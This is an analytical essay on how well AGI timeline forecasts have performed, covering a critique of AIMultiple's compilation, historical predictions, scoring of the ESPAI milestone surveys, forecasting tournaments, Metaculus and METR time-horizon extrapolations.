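In March 2025, Amodei's company, Anthropic, told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this forecast and expresses scepticism about it. The forecast is bold, but it isn't a forecast of a singularity, and 2026 is the early end of its range. By February 2026, Dilmegani and Ermut had replaced the entry with a forecast of AGI around 2027.

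The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from new technology, published a blog post about the compilation titled *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* According to the post, "some experts" think the singularity could come within the next year. Musk's entry mentions only AI smarter than any human, so this claim most likely comes from the single line about Amodei. The post also refers to nearly 8,600 "expert predictions", but 3,290 of them (38%) came from Metaculus, where anyone can take part.

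Live Science's summary of the surveys has problems too. It reports that scientists generally expect AGI before 2040, 20 years earlier than they used to. Dilmegani had written "around 2040", apparently based on the incorrect ESPAI date. With the correct date, the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is only 13 years. The article also treats a median date as a deadline and defines AGI as having "superhuman intelligence", a higher standard than Dilmegani's.

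Longterm Wiki's *AGI/Singularity Timing* also gives the compilation more authority by calling it a "meta-analysis", though it warns that the sources vary in rigour. In a meta-analysis, researchers normally search for studies by stated rules, assess their quality and combine estimates of the same quantity. Dilmegani and Ermut do none of this in a way that readers can check.

### What the page is good for

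The compilation is a convenient way to find the original surveys. Dilmegani and Ermut link to most of them, along with the platforms' questions and many of the interviews behind the individual forecasts. They also answer readers and correct some of their mistakes. But it is safer to quote dates from the surveys themselves, since even the date for the largest survey on the page was wrong for at least nine months.

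The page also supports the claim that forecasts moved earlier after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, provided one compares forecasts from the same source and ignores the averages. The clearest example is the shift between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys. In 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, and in January 2026 it gave a 50% chance by 2041. Hassabis's forecast moved from "by 2035" in the May 2025 version of the page to 2028 or 2029.

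Altman's move from 2035 to 2026 is a poor example, though it looks like the most dramatic change, because the two forecasts are for different things. The 2035 date came from a 2024 blog post in which he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, while the 2026 date is for a system that meets OpenAI's definition of AGI.

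## How past forecasts have turned out

AIMultiple's page lists researchers, company founders and Metaculus volunteers together without showing which of them have been right before. Most AGI dates can't be checked yet because they are still in the future. The available evidence of accuracy comes from old predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed, and from forecasts of nearer milestones, some by the same people who gave the AGI dates.

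Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that they were often too imprecise to score. In 1977, for example, the AI pioneer John McCarthy expected the necessary work to take "five to 500 years", a forecast that no one can show was too optimistic before 2477.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 20% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen.

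If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and it arrives in 2029, that doesn't refute the forecast, because one in five such events should happen. But anyone who had equally trusted a rival who said 60% should now trust the rival three times as much as the first forecaster, because the rival gave three times the probability to what happened.

A set of forecasts is more informative than a single one. If ten unrelated events each had a 20% chance of happening, there would be less than a 1% chance of six or more happening, so six would be strong evidence that the probabilities were too low. But AI milestones are related. One better language model can write essays, translate and answer questions, so six early milestones may all result from one unexpected advance, which would make them weaker evidence.

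For median dates, the equivalent test is that about half of the events should arrive before their dates and half after.

### Simon and other early misses

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this from a 1965 book, which puts the deadline at 1985 instead of 1980. Machines were far from capable of this in either year.

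Luke Muehlhauser, who traced many early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy in 2016, thinks it is unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and in services that involve meeting customers. This only tells us which jobs he thought people would keep, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. His claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

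The mathematician I. J. Good revised his dates several times. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years his date moved 16 years later, and the range he gave in 1970 ended in 2004.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was less optimistic. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser also warns that some famous examples exaggerate the hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. People like to quote confident predictions that failed, so a collection of well-known predictions will contain too many of them.

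The 1972 poll that Michie reported avoids this problem because it recorded everyone's answer. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years (by 1992), and another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years (by 2022). If no machine had reached adult human level by 2022, a majority of respondents were too optimistic.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

The best-known study of old AGI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It used the 95 dated predictions in the collection described earlier, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave probabilities, he took the year by which they put the chance at 50%. If a prediction concerned a somewhat weaker or stronger AI, he used its date unchanged.

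Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. One is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between age and predicted time to AI, so this explanation probably isn't right.

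Another claim about forecasts is that they always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to interest people but too far off for the forecaster to be embarrassed if it fails. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those that had already failed.

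The comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached their prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil was in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures using four groups.

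| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists, but there are so few predictions in each group that the exact percentages mean little.

The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks, because long forecasts from recent decades could not have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1995, for example, could have failed by then only if it put AI no more than 17 years away. The failed group was therefore bound to consist mostly of short and medium forecasts.

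AI Impacts re-examined the same collection. It removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some entries that weren't about general AI, then added a few missing ones, which left 65 predictions. It recorded the year from which each person seemed to consider AI more likely than not, rather than a midpoint. This matters for vague statements, because Armstrong's rule could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

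Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. This is the most worrying result for anyone using such dates, because people who were learning from experience should have predicted shorter waits as time passed or explained why AI had turned out to be harder. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic: all gave less than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only $(1/2)^6=1.6\%$ of the time.

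Among the predictions made since 2000 in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty. None of these predictions has come true, so they can't show which group is more accurate.

### Twenty milestones due by 2026

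The ESPAI surveys also covered smaller achievements. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked when 32 milestones would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach them in less than a year if it chose to. The combined forecasts put 20 of the 32 within ten years. All 20 predicted dates have now passed, so these forecasts can be scored fairly.

Counting early and late milestones before they are all due is misleading. A milestone forecast for 2026 could already have been met by 2023, but it could not count as late until 2026 had passed. A count in 2023 would therefore make AI progress look faster than forecast even if the forecast dates were right on average.

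Two people graded the full list in 2023. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted 11. They disagreed only about school essays, which only Alexander counted. The table below uses their judgments for milestones reached by then and the abilities of later systems for the rest. "On time" means within a year of the forecast.

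| Result | Milestones, with the year forecast in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Early (5) | Transcribe speech (2024); write simple Python programs (2024); answer open-ended factual questions (2026); answer questions without a definite answer (2026); write a good school history essay (2026) |
| On time (5) | Group unfamiliar images (mid-2020); play poker at World Series level (2020); learn to sort very long lists (2022); answer simple factual questions (2023); translate as well as a fluent amateur (2024) |
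| Late (5) | Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* (2019) and *StarCraft II* (2022); fold laundry as fast as shop staff (2022); beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play (2023); assemble any LEGO set (2024) |
| Disputed (5) | Do telephone banking (2024); recognise an object from one picture (2025); read aloud like a voice actor (2025); beat professional testers at all Atari games (2025); learn to translate speech from subtitled films (2026) |

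The date for grouping images is the median respondent's, as Alexander reports it. In 2023 both graders judged that AI had not yet met the translation milestone, but the large language models of 2024 and 2025 translate most kinds of text between major languages at least as well as a fluent amateur.

The disputed cases depend on the exact wording of the milestones. Companies now use AI to answer customers' calls, but the milestone requires that it annoy customers no more than human staff do. A synthetic voice has to fool even an expert listener. Current models can often recognise an object after seeing one picture, but they have to do so in as wide a range of settings as a typical person can. Both graders marked the Atari milestone as unmet. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games in 2020, five years earlier than forecast, but there are more Atari games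 than that. Developers have little reason to try teaching a system to translate from subtitled films, because they have much better data.

Even "late" is debatable for the three games, because the question was what a leading laboratory *could* do, and laboratories largely lost interest in *Angry Birds*. Assuming a determined team would have succeeded at the games, only laundry and LEGO are clearly late.

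The forecasts were balanced overall, with about as many milestones coming early as late. But Levermore noted in 2023 that AI had moved faster than forecast in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics, and later results fit this pattern. ESPAI's definition of human-level AI requires machines to do every task, so its arrival depends more on tasks where progress is slow, such as folding laundry, than on those where it is fast, such as writing essays.

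### The probabilities behind the dates

Alexander calls the 2016 experts' accuracy "mind-boggling" because they predicted that AI would be able to write school essays in 2023, the year he judged that it could. That was the median answer when people were asked to name a year. Grace and colleagues combined those answers with responses to the other framing of the question and published 2026, which was three years too late by Alexander's judgment. The experts therefore look exactly right or somewhat pessimistic, depending on which figure is used.

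Levermore scored probabilities instead of dates. He took the years by which the median respondent gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of feasibility, and used them to check what should have been feasible five and a half years after the survey.

| Chance given | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

These results are consistent with good calibration, though the two higher rows together contain only eight milestones. Levermore estimates that the experts expected about nine milestones in total, close to the ten that he counted.

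He gives them a Brier score of 0.21, where zero is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score to 0.27 or 0.29, so the experts were about right on the general speed of progress. He also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones to test whether the experts knew which would come first, and this worsened the score to 0.31.

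That last comparison flatters the experts, because shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong milestones. A better comparison is someone who expected nine of the 32 but had no idea which, and so gave each one a 28% chance. With ten milestones reached, that person's score is

$$\frac{10}{32}(1-0.28)^2+\frac{22}{32}(0.28)^2\approx0.22.$$

The experts did only slightly better. Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down to the nearest stated figure, which probably made their results slightly worse. Even so, their knowledge of individual areas seems to have helped much less than their sense of the overall pace.

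### The surprises after 2022

The same questions produced much worse forecasts in 2022. Alexander reports that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later, but none could have come later yet, because the earliest date on their list was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. The stronger evidence against the forecasts is that respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

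Some of these milestones had already happened. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents forecast that milestone for 2027. They may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. That assumption can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

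Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a fairly hard problem, whatever the current year is. If so, the 2016 respondents may have done well partly because AI happened to advance at the pace their usual numbers implied. To test this, he compared the dates given in 2016 and 2022. People with firm beliefs and no new information would give the same date both times, while people who always name the same number of years would give a date six years later the second time. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two predictions.

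The largest errors have been on milestones that seemed decades away in 2016. The combined forecast for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was about 2050. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The system had far more computation available than a student does, but the forecast still looks about 25 years too late. AI systems have also begun to produce new research proofs, so the 2059 forecast for routinely proving publishable theorems is probably much too late as well.

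The 2023 survey added several practical tasks. AI Impacts asked each respondent about four of 39 tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task. The combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028, and likewise for building a payment-processing website from scratch. Coding agents in 2026 can carry out a routine fine-tuning job from a short instruction, so that milestone counts as early. They can also build a working payment site, but that milestone is disputed because such a site has to be secure, and a successful demonstration doesn't establish that it is.

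### Tournaments, panels and platforms

Forecasters with a strong record were surprised too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2035. Experts gave it 8.6%, with a median date of 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

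An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases, so this is much stronger evidence against the forecasters than the 20% example above. It's still one question, and people cite it because the result was so surprising. But both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Despite their skill at forecasting elections and wars, the superforecasters were less accurate here than the experts.

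LEAP's panel seems to have made a similar mistake. Its median forecast for 2026 on the Hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions, was 14%, but the actual score was 33%. Calibrated forecasters should see scores above their median half the time, so how bad the miss is depends on how likely panelists thought a score of 33% or more was.

Metaculus has a longer record. Alexander reports an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 0.88 points on AI questions, compared with 1.25 points on all questions. Alexander describes the advantage on AI as about half as big, though 0.88 is 70% of 1.25. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site may have asked harder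 questions about it.

Most of those questions were about the near future, so the record provides little evidence about AGI dates. Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, the opposite direction from most of the surprises above. During the same period, AI systems became much better at mathematics and programming.

A median forecast moves later as time passes without the event, so this shift needn't mean that forecasters became more pessimistic. The date also depends partly on when someone attempts the question's four tests, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

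### Forecasts from measured trends

Some forecasters extend a measured trend instead of asking for opinions. Many use the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes half the time. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a target $H^*$ after

$$D\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}\text{ months}.$$

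For a system with a horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 72 months |

All of these dates are far earlier than the 2047 date in ESPAI's 2023 survey. They assume that the trend will continue and that the chosen horizon corresponds to the event people care about. Progress could slow if money, electricity or data run short, or the doubling time could shorten if AI speeds up research. A system that completes half of the year-long programming projects it attempts may still be too unreliable for most office jobs and unable to do physical ones.

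Armstrong and Sotala describe older trend forecasts that expected AI once computers matched the brain in speed or number of connections. They distinguish progress through "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from progress that needs new insights. Forecasters can predict grind fairly well, but they need to show that it is enough to produce AI, and many never tried. Forecasts based on METR's trend also need to show this, though the trend is a better starting point because it measures what AI systems do instead of hardware speed.

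In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI matches the best human programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. At that pace, the programming milestone would come 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028. Progress was still faster than most survey respondents had expected.

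The scenario also had AGI arriving earlier than some of its authors forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that one of them, Eli Lifland, had a median AGI date of around 2031.

### From early benchmarks to early AGI

If experts keep underestimating how well AI will do on tests, their AGI dates may also be too late. This argument is strongest for the 2022 ESPAI wave, in which the same group of researchers forecast dates for both the milestones and human-level AI. They expected several milestones to take years when the first was only months away. If they didn't know how close AI already was to those milestones, they probably based their later dates on an underestimate of existing AI.

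It's hard to say how large a correction this justifies. A typical forecast for the ChatGPT milestones was five years, but they took three months, a twentieth of that time. Subtracting five years from the 2022 respondents' date for human-level AI moves it from 2060 to 2055. Dividing their 37-year wait by twenty instead reduces it to less than two years, which would mean that machines were doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2024. That didn't happen, so the forecast for human-level AI can't have been too long by the same factor.

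The main reply to the argument is that benchmarks may improve faster than general ability. Test designers need questions with clear answers that a computer can mark quickly. Developers can train systems on similar questions, and a well-known test gives them a reason to. Much paid work has vague goals, takes months and gives little feedback, which makes it harder to test and train for. Progress on the 2016 milestones has been uneven, with mathematics arriving decades earlier than forecast and laundry later.

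This reply is weaker for some of the early milestones, such as transcribing speech and writing code, because people are paid to do those things. If systems also keep improving on longer, messier tasks, the difference between benchmarks and work will explain less of the experts' error. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking LEAP's panel to forecast METR's time horizon as well as AGI, which should eventually allow the planned comparison of near and distant forecasts.

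Early evidence from another survey suggests that how accurately people forecast the near future may have little to do with when they expect AGI. Epoch AI compared the 2025 forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI also notes that large improvements on benchmarks may or may not lead to wider effects on society. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away, while Lifland's median was only a few years away. People who disagree that much about AGI can still make similar forecasts of the next year's test scores, so checking those scores will not show which of them is right about AGI.
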